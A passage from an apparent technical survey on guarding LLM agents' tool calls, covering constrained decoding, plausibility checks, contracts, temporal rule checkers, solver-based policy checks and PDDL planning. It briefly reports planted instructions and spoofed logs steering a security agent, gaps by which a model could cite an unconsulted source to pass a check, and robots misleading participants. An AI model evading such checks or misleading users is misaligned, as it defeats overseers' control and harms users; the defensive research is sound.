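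That helps in this case, but it could also do harm. If the invented operation were `delete_draft`, also with probability 0.5, its probability would go to `delete`, raising it to 0.7. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this kind of masking myopic because the engine checks only whether the next token is allowed. Other methods aim to rescale the probabilities of complete outputs, which would give 0.6 to `archive` and 0.4 to `delete` however the names are split into tokens. Exact sampling of that kind is intractable, so practical versions approximate it.

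### When nothing on the list is right

Without the mask, the harness would have received `archive_all` and returned an error because no such operation exists. The mask forces the model to choose an existing operation, so the model may instead make a valid call that deletes a message, and a check against the schema will not catch the mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot make a correct answer less likely, under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and any earlier reasoning must stay the same, and the constraint must permit the correct answer. If $Y^*$ is that answer, then

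$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ along the way exceeds 1. In the single-token example, `archive` rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which is a real gain if archiving one message is a sensible start. But the same division also raises the probability of `delete`. If the right response is "I have no operation for that" and the schema has no place for it, the correct answer is outside the permitted set and the proof does not apply.

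An explicit "none of these" option makes abstaining a valid output again. It can be an extra operation with a field for the reason, or permission to reply in ordinary text instead of making a call. The mask then scales up the probability of abstaining by the same factor as every other allowed option, so a model that gives little weight to abstaining will still rarely abstain. Suppose the model gives 0.4 to `archive_all`, which the mask blocks, 0.3 to `archive`, 0.1 to `delete` and 0.2 to `none_of_these`. After masking, `archive` has 0.5, `delete` about 0.17 and `none_of_these` about 0.33.

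A harness with access to the probabilities could also treat a low $Z_t$ as a warning. In the single-token example, the engine discarded half of the model's probability while the model was choosing an operation, so the harness could stop there and ask the user. The signal would be noisy, because a misspelling of a real name lowers $Z_t$ as much as an invented operation does. It would also miss the case where `_all` is a separate token, unless the harness kept checking until the name was complete.

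There is little direct evidence on such options. Nguyen and colleagues restricted answers to forms that the correct answer should always fit, such as a whole number from 0 to 999 for a competition problem, so their tests don't address abstaining.

Since at least the early use of function calling, OpenAI's name for structured tool calls, people have hoped that a model will ask when a request involves something not on its list. Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2024), in *Exploring a GPT-based large language model for variable autonomy*, had 12 people direct three simulated robots by voice in virtual reality, with GPT-4 controlling each robot. Each robot had a list of functions and the objects it could use with them, and could call a function or reply in words. The researchers expected that a robot asked to pick up an object missing from the list would ask for clarification.

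GPT-4 did ask, sometimes more than was useful. When one participant told a robot to go to the blue trash can, it replied that no such place was on its list and asked whether it should go to the trash bin instead. Lakhnati and colleagues call this an outlier and write that the robots could generally make the connection. They still call function calls "a double-edged sword", since the lists kept the model within bounds but may also have made it pedantic. The robots also occasionally convinced participants of false things about the simulated world. The study does not count how often GPT-4 asked when it should have, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but not that developers can rely on it.

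### Turning an OpenAPI file into a constraint

Maninger and colleagues tested constrained decoding on web services, which have more complicated interfaces than a short list of tools. The models completed JavaScript code that sends a request. The main set has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of the Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack APIs. A typical task is to save a project as a template with a given name. In one version the model writes the whole request, and in another it receives the correct endpoint and fills in only the arguments. The test program runs the code without contacting the service, captures the request and compares it with the correct one.

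They wrote a program that translates an OpenAPI file into regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The constraint narrows as the model writes:

- Once the model has written a method, only addresses that support that method remain possible.
- Once it has written an address, only that endpoint's parameters remain possible.
- Once it has named a parameter, only values of the right type remain possible.

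The expressions also keep the model from repeating a parameter or closing the list before it has supplied all the required ones. The team checked the translator on 34 real specifications and 125 hand-made examples of code that the constraints should accept or reject.

The translator enforces OpenAPI's types but not its numeric ranges or its formats, such as email addresses. It also cannot control a value that the code passes through a variable, because the constrained text contains only the variable's name.

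Illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero for all 23 models that could use the constraints. The constraints rule out these errors by design, so the share of correct requests is more informative. The table gives averages over the open models, including those that scored zero. "Retrieval" means that a search program first finds the five endpoint descriptions most similar to the task and adds them to the prompt.

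| Correct requests | Model alone | Retrieval | Constrained decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, whole request | 9% | 14% | 28% | 37% |
| Main set, arguments only | 26% | 25% | 57% | 48% |
| Real-world set, whole request | 40% | 39% | 50% | 51% |
| Real-world set, arguments only | 53% | 56% | 63% | 62% |

Maninger and colleagues report that constrained decoding improved scores on the main set by 209% for whole requests and 143% for arguments. These figures average each model's relative gain and leave out models that started at zero, so models with very low starting scores have a large effect. StarCoder 1B, for example, rose from 3% to 19%, a gain of 477%. Even with constrained decoding, nearly three quarters of whole requests were wrong. The best open model under constraint, Code Llama 70B, reached 50%, while GPT-4o reached 58% without constraint.

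In one model, StarCoder2 15B, constrained decoding eliminated invented endpoints but mostly replaced them with calls to the wrong endpoint or broken code. Without constraints, the model named an endpoint that does not exist in 26% of whole-request tasks, and with constraints it never did. But the share of tasks with the correct endpoint rose only from 56% to 58%, while requests to a real but wrong endpoint rose from 16% to 27% and code that did not run rose from 2% to 15%. Correct requests still increased from 25% to 46%, mainly because the model got more of the arguments right.

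Other models' code also ran less often when constrained. Among models that had produced any runnable code, the share of whole requests that ran fell from 92% to 81%. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the mask may distort the model's probabilities.

The real-world set has 28 tasks, covering 11 APIs, that the team built from GitHub code. Constrained decoding raised correctness for whole requests on it by 69%, but the improvement came entirely from seven Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models that had scored between 0 and 18% without the constraint. Most of these had failed to produce code that ran on the main set, so the constraint mostly helped by correcting their syntax. The other 16 models did slightly worse on average with the constraint.

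Retrieval had mixed effects. The five descriptions included the correct endpoint in 95.2% of tasks, and the average gain on whole requests in the main set was about 100%. With retrieval, StarCoder2 15B chose the correct endpoint in 87% of tasks, far more than constrained decoding achieved, but only 33% of its requests were fully correct. Many models given parameter descriptions added parameters that the task did not need, such as Asana's `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that appears in the description of every Asana endpoint. Constrained decoding cannot prevent this, because the extra parameters are legal.

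Combining retrieval with constrained decoding gave the highest score on whole requests in the main set, 67% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. However, the combination made one model worse on whole requests in that set and two worse on arguments, while constrained decoding alone made none worse. Retrieval gives the model information about which endpoint suits the task, and constrained decoding only removes endpoints that do not exist, so neither replaces the other.

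These results come from open models released by 2024 that had no instruction training and were writing program code. Agents usually make simpler calls, and current models are much stronger, so the error rates do not apply to today's agents, but enforcing names probably still helps them. In Iyer's trials with agents, almost all calls to unlisted tools came from models writing free text.

Enforcement in the team's prototype cut one model's speed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, but the team cites engines that precompute most of the masks and add almost no delay.

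### Do format limits harm reasoning?

A developer may hesitate to enforce a schema because it might make the model less capable. In *Let Me Speak Freely*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared answers in enforced JSON, answers in a requested format, and answers in ordinary language that a second step converted. They concluded that strict formats may hinder tasks that need reasoning but help with classification, where the format limits the possible answers. Converting the answers afterwards barely reduced performance. The company dottxt replied the same year that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair.

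Lee and colleagues later tried to separate the effect of a prompt that asks for a format such as JSON, which changes the model's task before it writes anything, from the effect of the mask, which acts only during writing. They tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. For the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these the effect was already present with the prompt alone.

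Three newer proprietary models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format. But when the mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59.4 points, though enforcing JSON did not lower it.

Nguyen and colleagues held the prompt and expected format fixed and varied only whether the mask was applied, on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. Enforcing the form alone helped little when the model already followed instructions. The steadier gains, of up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also used knowledge about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. An `enum` of valid operations is a constraint of the same kind. The schemas in the study had only one or two fields, so the result may not extend to the long nested arguments of some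 real tools.

A model's spare capacity seems to matter too. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% whether or not it had to answer in JSON, while a Haiku model lost 36 points on the same task. The paper attributes the loss to having to reason and write valid JSON at the same time. Even a strong model can lose accuracy on hard problems, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics. The Haiku result is hard to reconcile with the one from Lee and colleagues, unless the tasks or model versions explain the difference.

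The worst losses appear in very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied models with fewer than three billion parameters, which developers use on phones and other cheap hardware. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A downstream program would accept all of these wrong outputs, so a monitor that counted only schema errors would show an improvement.

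In a calendar task, Ray found that 91.5% of tool calls were correct when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when the decoder enforced a tool-call schema. All outputs were valid under both conditions. If a model's own outputs always satisfy a constraint, masking should leave them nearly unchanged. The drop therefore probably came from some difference between the conditions other than the mask, such as the prompt, the required structure of the call or a decoder stricter about spacing than the validator.

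The studies agree on a remedy, which Ray sums up as "reason free, constrain late". The model first reasons in ordinary text, and the engine enforces the schema only on the final call. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, either by reformatting a free answer in a second pass or by letting the model think before it writes the structured output. In *Capacity, Not Format*, delaying the structure recovered 80 to 87% of the lost accuracy in the weaker models. A second pass nearly doubles the text the model generates. In a variant by Nguyen and colleagues, the model reasons freely until a special token switches the constraint on, which adds fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

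## Plausibility checks: catching calls that are well formed but wrong

If a user asks an agent to send a friend half of an $84 bill, a transfer of $24 can satisfy the schema and still be wrong, because half is $42. The harness has a chance of catching this mistake only if it compares the call with something outside the schema, such as the user's spending limit or the record of earlier calls.

A plausibility check is ordinary code that makes this comparison. It is a function $c(a, s, h)$ that returns "run" or "refuse", where $a$ is the proposed call, $s$ is the current state of the systems the agent works on, and $h$ is the history of earlier calls and their results. A check that runs after the call also receives the new result $r$. Kinds of plausibility check differ in which of these inputs they use.

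| Kind | What the code compares | Example from the bill errand |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An argument with a limit | The amount is above 0 and at most $100 |
| Current state | The call with what the system holds now | The payer's account is open and holds enough money |
| Order of events | The call with earlier calls | The user approved the payment before the transfer |
| Origin of a value | An argument with the record of where values came from | The payee's account number came from a lookup in the contacts |
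| Result | The outcome with what should have happened | The balance fell by $42 |

Range checks are the plausibility checks closest to schema validation, because a schema can set a fixed maximum. If the user can change the limit, the check has to look it up when the call is made. Few developers write even these checks, judging by the open-source agents that Weng and colleagues examined.

### Preconditions and postconditions

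Preconditions and postconditions are much older than language models. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a notation for reasoning about programs, now usually written $\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$. It means that if the precondition $P$ is true before command $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ is true afterwards. Bertrand Meyer later built a software design method, design by contract, around these conditions. The calling code must ensure that the precondition holds, and the called routine must then deliver the postcondition, so a violation shows which side has the bug.

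Because a language model makes the calls, the harness has to test the precondition on every call. Each test covers only one call, whereas Hoare's method aims at a proof that covers every run of a program. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines adding a precondition to a tool as creating a new tool that has the same inputs and code but is allowed to run in fewer states. The set $R$ of states that the agent can reach can therefore shrink but not grow.

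*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a Hoare-style contract of preconditions and postconditions. The system keeps a table of trusted facts, lets the model call only tools whose preconditions the table satisfies, and adds a result to the table only if it meets the tool's postcondition. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate solved 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points more tasks than the best competing method on one benchmark and 5 to 6 points more on another. It also has its own procedure for finding suitable tools, so the contracts may not account for all of the gain.

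ToolGate discards any result that fails its postcondition. That is sensible for a lookup but risky for a payment. If the bank has moved the money but returned a garbled receipt, discarding the receipt leaves no trace of the payment in the table, and the model may well pay again. When an operation that changes the world fails its postcondition, the harness should stop until code or a person has found out what happened.

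A postcondition can also cover the steps inside an operation. In Marron's (2025) *Trustworthy-by-Construction Agentic APIs*, for example, an operation that rents out a sailboat may report success only if the event log contains a safe weather forecast for that day and an approved reservation for the same day and number of boats. An unmet postcondition can likewise stop a behaviour tree from moving to its next step.

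### A payment rule in four stages

In the 2026 paper, Marron develops the specification of `transfer` in four stages, using a language in which the conditions are runnable code.

The initial specification gives only the types of the three arguments. Marron considers this dangerous even for a caller with human-level intelligence, and cites costly human errors in banking, including an accidental payment of $900 million.

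The next version requires the amount to be above 0 and at most $100. This blocks negative amounts, typos that put the amount out of range, and large payments that someone has talked the agent into making. But the $100 limit is fixed in the specification, so it doesn't adjust when the user's needs change.

The third version takes the limit from the user's settings. It also declares that the operation needs an authorisation token and touches only the payer's account, so an implementation that uploaded account details to another server would violate the specification. Marron's own runtime can enforce this declaration, while other platforms may need a virtual machine to enforce it or may offer only partial protection.

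The last version adds an exception for payments that the user has approved. If $L$ is the user's limit and $E$ the log of events so far, the condition is

$$0 < \text{amt} \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\text{amt} \le L \ \ \text{or}\ \ \text{Approve}(\text{payee}, \text{amt}) \in E\big)$$

The log counts as evidence because only the runtime can add to it, and the runtime does so from the actual results of calls, so the model cannot meet the condition by writing that the user agreed. Each approval covers one payee and one amount, so approving $130 for one friend does not permit $1,300 or a payment to someone else. Since the approval is already in the log, the check does not have to query an outside system whose answer might change before the money moves.

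The table applies the rules to several payments, with a limit of $100 throughout.

| Proposed transfer | Types only | Amount limits | Limits or logged approval | Should it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,200 for half of $84 (lost decimal point) | Run | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| $42 for half of $84 | Run | Run | Run | Yes |
| $24 for half of $84 (swapped digits) | Run | Run | Run | No |
| $130 for half of $260, before approval | Run | Refuse | Refuse | Yes, if the user agrees |
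| $130 for half of $260, after approval | Run | Refuse | Run | Yes |
| The same $130 a second time | Run | Refuse | Run | No |
| The same $42 a second time | Run | Run | Run | No |

The rule accepts all 10,000 amounts from one cent to $100, but only $42 is half of $84. Passing the check therefore shows only that the call breaks none of the written plausibility rules, not that the amount is correct or even that there was a bill. A rejected call can also be correct, as when $130 was the right share of the larger bill. In that case, the false alarm meant asking the user one extra question.

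Marron acknowledges in a footnote that the final version still allows a double payment, and also an unapproved transfer that happens to match an approved amount. The condition requires an approval to be in the log, and using the approval does not remove it. A stricter rule would compare counts:

$$\#\,\text{Approve}(\text{payee}, \text{amt}) \;>\; \#\,\text{Transfer}(\text{payee}, \text{amt})$$

Marron's language can express this stricter rule, because conditions on the log are ordinary code and can count events. The rule would stop the second $130 transfer but not the second $42 one, which never needed approval. The harness could recognise and refuse that repeat only if each transfer carried an identifier for the bill it settles.

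If the bill arrives as structured data with a field for the total, code can check the payment exactly by dividing 84 by 2, but then it could also have calculated the amount without the model. Marron's script uses a model because the total is in a free-text message. A message that falsely gives the bill as $190 would lead to a payment of $95, which is under the limit.

### Where a value came from

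An origin check would treat the invented account number `acct-2203` differently from one that the agent had looked up. It needs a record of each call's arguments and results, and of which later steps used those results, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) sets out. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives a procedure for finding the origin of a value:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user entered or a trusted constant, it takes that origin.
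2. Otherwise, if it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result, it takes the origin of that field.
3. Otherwise, if it is clearly a transformation of known values, it takes their combined origin.
4. Otherwise, if the argument carries authority, the value gets a low-trust label.
5. For any other argument, a language model classifies the origin, and a low-confidence answer leads to a cautious label.

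An invented payee matches nothing, so it ends at step 4. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) is just as strict and treats any value from an unknown source as if an attacker had supplied it.

However, a wrong value can still match text in the source. If the friend's message is dated 24 May, a simple search for the mistaken amount of 24 would find a match in the date. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) therefore traces how the agent derived the value, including the intermediate facts. For the bill, those facts would be that the total is $84 and that the user owes half, and each would need its own supporting passage, which the date doesn't provide. The check also has to rank sources, or it will pass a planted account number.

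Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (2026), measured what origin checks add. The agent, built on GPT-4, responded to computer-security alerts and could block network addresses or disconnect machines. Agent-Lock, the layer between the agent and its tools, checked each action against lists of critical machines, maintenance windows and a trust score for the evidence. On cases with planted instructions or spoofed logs, the unprotected agent took a harmful or incorrect action 22% of the time. Checking only the schema reduced this to 18%, and the full set of checks reduced it to zero. With the origin check off, 8 of 10 planted instructions succeeded, compared with none when it was on. The test used only 50 synthetic incidents, so the zeros are weak evidence about real networks.

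A sample rule in Addington's paper also has a gap, because it takes the name of the evidence source from the proposed action, which the model wrote. A model that names a trusted source it never consulted would pass the rule, unless another check looks up the cited log entry. Marron's log avoids this problem because the model cannot write to it.

### Whether the call's assumptions hold

Shan and colleagues counted coding agents' false assumptions about files and modules, then built StateMirror to catch calls based on such assumptions before they run. It extracts the assumptions from the proposed command or code and checks each one against the workspace without changing anything. If an assumption is false, the agent gets a message naming the mismatch. If StateMirror can't determine whether an assumption is true, it lets the action through.

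On 2,508 actions labelled by human experts, 94% of StateMirror's warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines that precision with the share of bad calls found, was 0.817, which implies that it found about 72% of them. The best language model used as a judge reached an F1 of about 0.60 and took a median of 17.7 seconds per action, against 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. The labelled actions came from failed runs, and the researchers picked candidates by searching for signs of failure, so the share of false warnings may be higher in everyday use.

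StateMirror can fail open without much harm, because a call to a missing file usually returns an error. In the recorded runs, agents that recovered from such an error needed a median of three more steps. On 79 live tasks, StateMirror cut running time by 15.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

Agent-Lock fails closed, treating any machine missing from its list as critical and refusing to shut it down. It refreshes that list only once an hour, so a machine that became critical ten minutes ago may still have its old label. Any check against a copy of the state can be out of date in the same way.

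### Rules that span several calls

Some rules cannot be tested on a single call. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a rule as a triggering event, conditions to test and an action to take if they hold. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. A transfer triggers the rule, which requires the user's confirmation if the recipient is not a family member, so a payment to the son goes through but one to a new colleague called Bob has to wait. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider. The conditions are functions in ordinary code that can read the agent's history, so developers can write rules that depend on earlier steps.

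AgentSpec was tested on a simulated household robot, among other agents. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet. The robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category without rules and none with them. Evaluating a condition took one to three milliseconds.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose rule language has operators for the sequence of events, such as Before and After. In a customer-service example, `get_order_details` may run only if an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` succeeded and returned the owner of that order. The rule covers the sequence of events, where the customer's identity came from and the current state of the order.

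A rule about later events is harder to check, because the agent may still comply. If every opened file must be closed, an open file is not yet a violation. Agent-C handles this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. Let $\tau$ be the record of calls so far with the proposed call added, and $\Psi$ the rules. The solver tests whether

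$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

can be true, where the double brackets stand for translation into logic. It can if at least one possible continuation obeys every rule. If there is none, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker that rules out further calls, so a file that is still open now makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

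The researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. "Solved" in the table means the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

| Model and domain | Followed the rules, unrestricted | Followed the rules, Agent-C | Solved, unrestricted | Solved, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
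| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C never runs a call that breaks a rule as written, but it holds only if no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. The gains in solved tasks are more informative. They are small for the stronger models, which are from 2025, and today's models may need the rules less often. The rules still helped against hostile users. In 17 retail conversations designed to get a forbidden result, unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one 29% of the time, and with Agent-C it never did.

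With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec solved fewer retail tasks than Agent-C (37.4%) but slightly more airline tasks (38.7%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, so AgentSpec's developers might have done better. Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 for the unrestricted agent.

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) also use a solver, but start from a company's written policy. A domain expert turns the policy into logical conditions and lists the facts needed to check each tool's calls. Before a call runs, a language model (GPT-4o) extracts these facts from the conversation and the call's arguments, and the solver tests whether they are compatible with the policy. If not, the agent receives the conditions that clash and may try again, up to three times, before control returns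 to the user. They tested the method on the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline policy is 1,242 words long.

The checker cut the share of invalid calls among the agent's data-changing calls from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall success was about the same but more consistent across repeated attempts. The chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed fell by 26% as $k$ rose from one to four, compared with 40% without the checker. Both the agent and the simulated customer ran on GPT-4.1, an older model.

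### Who writes the rules

The solver can only apply the rules it has, and translating prose into logic is error-prone. Winston and colleagues tried four methods:

- A language model wrote the logic directly. The result was full of syntax errors and undefined symbols.
- The model repaired its output using the solver's error messages. This gave 50 to 60 lines of valid logic that left out many essential rules.
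- A commercial tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95% of the policy according to a language model acting as judge. Many of the rules were too loose.
- The researchers gave the same tool more specific instructions and corrected its output by hand. They used this version.

The loose rules show how a translation can look right and still fail. The policy allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The tool wrote

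$$\text{within24h} \Rightarrow \text{mayCancel}$$

and the checker lets a cancellation run if "mayCancel" can be true without contradicting anything. For a booking made three days ago, "within24h" is false, so the implication holds whatever "mayCancel" is. The solver finds no contradiction and the cancellation goes through. A human reader supplies the missing "only", but the logic has to state it:

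$$\text{mayCancel} \Leftrightarrow (\text{within24h} \lor \text{exception})$$

The researchers found some of these loose rules by running the benchmark and repairing whatever failed. They then tested the checker on that same benchmark, so its results on new tasks could be worse.

Hand-written rules can also be too permissive. In Kamath and colleagues' retail example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The condition they print accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", even if the card isn't in the customer's account. Another rule or the refund tool itself may catch this error.

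Language models can write useful first drafts of rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write AgentSpec rules, which stopped 87% of risky programs and 96% of hazardous household actions in the tests. Some rules were too narrow. One protected only the configuration files named in the examples, and another applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. In a test with a small model, these rules gave the same scores as the hand-written ones, though they contained some unnecessary checks.

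A policy may also lack a rule it needs. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, therefore start by identifying the people an agent affects, what each of them values and how the agent could damage it. Their example is an assistant that moves a meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. They derive from this the rules that private details must not reach anyone who isn't attending the event and that the assistant must email each attendee after every change. They sort such rules into four groups, according to whether the harness should block, require or allow a sequence of calls, or ask the user about it.

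Rules also go out of date. *ToolContractGate* (2026) ties each contract to a fingerprint of the approved OpenAPI file, so that an operator's approval of a tool's name does not silently extend to later versions of its interface. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that when a tool's behaviour contradicts its description, the description may be wrong.

### False refusals

Plausibility checks can also block correct calls, so counting the wrong calls they stop is not enough to evaluate them. In the household tests, AgentSpec's rules reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. One model-written rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Agent-Lock blocked 6% of valid responses to real threats.

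Wang and colleagues inspected the programs that AgentSpec's rules flagged in a coding agent and let harmless ones run. By their counts, they allowed 58 of 333, or about one in six. Every request in that test was meant to be risky, so the proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work.

When wrong calls are rare, most of a check's refusals can be mistakes. Suppose one call in 100 is wrong, and a check catches 90% of wrong calls while refusing 5% of correct ones. Among 1,000 calls, it stops 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. About 85% of its refusals are then mistakes, even though it judges about 95% of calls correctly. To avoid tiring users with prompts, Doshi and colleagues would ask them only when a decision could cause a real loss.

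Developers can measure the problem before enforcing any checks. ToolContractGate has a shadow mode, which lets every call run and records those the checks would have refused. The operator can then read the list and loosen rules that would have blocked legitimate work. Shadow mode offers no protection, so it suits operations whose mistakes people can undo.

A refusal does less harm when the agent can recover from it. If Agent-C stops an agent from reading an order, the agent can identify the customer and try again, which may be why the number of solved tasks rose. Winston and colleagues' checker also gave feedback, yet their agent made fewer correct changes. One difference is that Agent-C reads facts such as the owner of an order from the tools' data, while the other checker relies on a language model's reading of the conversation. The models, benchmark versions and rules also differed, so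 the cause is uncertain.

### When a second model does the checking

Some checks need a judgement that ordinary code can't make. Whether an email reveals something private may depend on what the title of an appointment implies. Developers often give such questions to a second language model, which can also confabulate. Doshi and colleagues note that the second model may not flag a sensitive title, or may block a harmless message.

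Kamath and colleagues tested a guard of this kind, DynaGuard, a model that reads the policy in English and judges each call. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, DynaGuard raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 37.7% to 77.1%, but the share of solved tasks fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. It still let the agent open a customer's order before confirming the customer's identity.

A check that looks purely logical can also depend on a language model. In Winston and colleagues' design, the solver's reasoning is exact, but GPT-4o supplies the facts. If GPT-4o wrongly extracts that the customer booked 20 hours ago, the solver will conclude from this that the cancellation complies with the policy. A missing fact can be just as harmful, because the solver looks for any values that satisfy the policy and may fill the gap with one that permits the call.

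A log does not remove the problem if it records a model's opinion. In a travel example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent may book a hotel only if the log contains a rating of at least 7, and a pending rating does not count. A language model with a fixed prompt can supply these ratings. Code can then verify that the model gave the hotel an 8, but not whether that rating is accurate.

Developers can reduce this risk by giving the second model a narrower job. It could point to the booking record instead of judging whether a cancellation is allowed, and code would then read the date from the record. The model might still point to the wrong booking, but it could no longer invent the date.

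## Plans made or checked outside the model

The checks described so far apply to each call after the model proposes it. Agent-C goes furthest by rejecting any call that leaves no way to continue within the rules, but it doesn't test whether the calls make progress toward the goal. A household robot could repeatedly open and close the fridge without breaking a rule. To check a whole course of action in advance, the harness needs a plan before any of it runs.

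### What makes a plan binding

A plan here is data that lists steps and determines what the executing software does. A model's stated reasoning can look much the same, but it doesn't constrain the model's calls. In the bread errand, the model may write "I will check the pantry, then the fridge" and then call `go_to(fridge)`. The harness acts only on the call, so nothing stops the model from going to the fridge first. A to-do list that the model keeps in a file doesn't constrain its calls either, unless code reads the file and refuses calls that depart from it.

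If a person deletes the pantry step from a plan that an engine runs, the robot skips the pantry, but it may still go there if the person deletes that step only from the model's reasoning. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) therefore score only the plans and actions that a system commits to. They ignore its explanations, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

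### The bread errand in PDDL

Classical planning is the branch of AI that searches for plans when every action has known, fixed effects. It defines a task as

$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the starting state and $G$ the set of goal states. The function $\gamma(s,a)$ gives the state that follows when action $a$ runs in state $s$, and it is undefined where $a$ is impossible. A plan is executable if every action is possible when its turn comes. It is valid if it is executable and also ends in a goal state.

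Nobody lists the states by hand. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes them in two files. The domain file holds the general rules, mainly the actions with their preconditions and effects. Here is one for the errand, with question marks for the blanks that each use of an action fills in:

```
(:action go-to
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (robot-at ?from)
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))

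(:action open
  :parameters (?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (not (is-open ?p)))
  :effect (is-open ?p))

(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (is-open ?p)
                     (in ?i ?p) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?i) (not (in ?i ?p))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The problem file describes one case. Suppose the robot stands at a pantry without a door and the bread is known to be in the fridge:

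```
(:objects pantry fridge - place  bread - item)
(:init (robot-at pantry) (is-open pantry)
       (in bread fridge) (hand-empty))
(:goal (holding bread))
```

Any fact missing from the starting list counts as false, so the fridge is closed.

A planner begins at the starting state and tries actions whose preconditions hold. At the pantry, the only action that changes anything is going to the fridge. There the robot can go back or open the door, and once the door is open it can pick up the bread. The problem has six reachable states, and a search that tries shorter plans first finds a three-step plan, which is to go to the fridge, open it and pick up the bread. Larger problems are much harder, because $n$ true-or-false facts allow up to $2^n$ states. Practical planners estimate the distance to the goal to avoid visiting most of them.

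A plan validator has an easier job, since it only has to simulate the plan it receives. Take a faulty plan in which the robot picks up the bread before opening the fridge:

| Step | What the validator finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `go-to pantry fridge` | The robot is at the pantry | Accepted; the robot is now at the fridge |
| 2. `pick-up bread fridge` | The robot is there, the bread is there and the hand is empty, but the fridge is closed | Rejected |
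| 3. `open fridge` | | Never reached |

VAL, the validator that most of this research uses, reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions, in this case step 2 and `(is-open fridge)`. If the plan stopped after opening the fridge, every step would run, but VAL would still reject the plan because the robot wouldn't be holding the bread.

### The model translates and a planner solves

Classical planners need input in PDDL, which few users can write. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate requests into PDDL. A human expert writes the domain file once, and the model writes the problem file from the user's request and one worked example. A planner then searches for a plan, which the model translates into ordinary language or passes to a robot.

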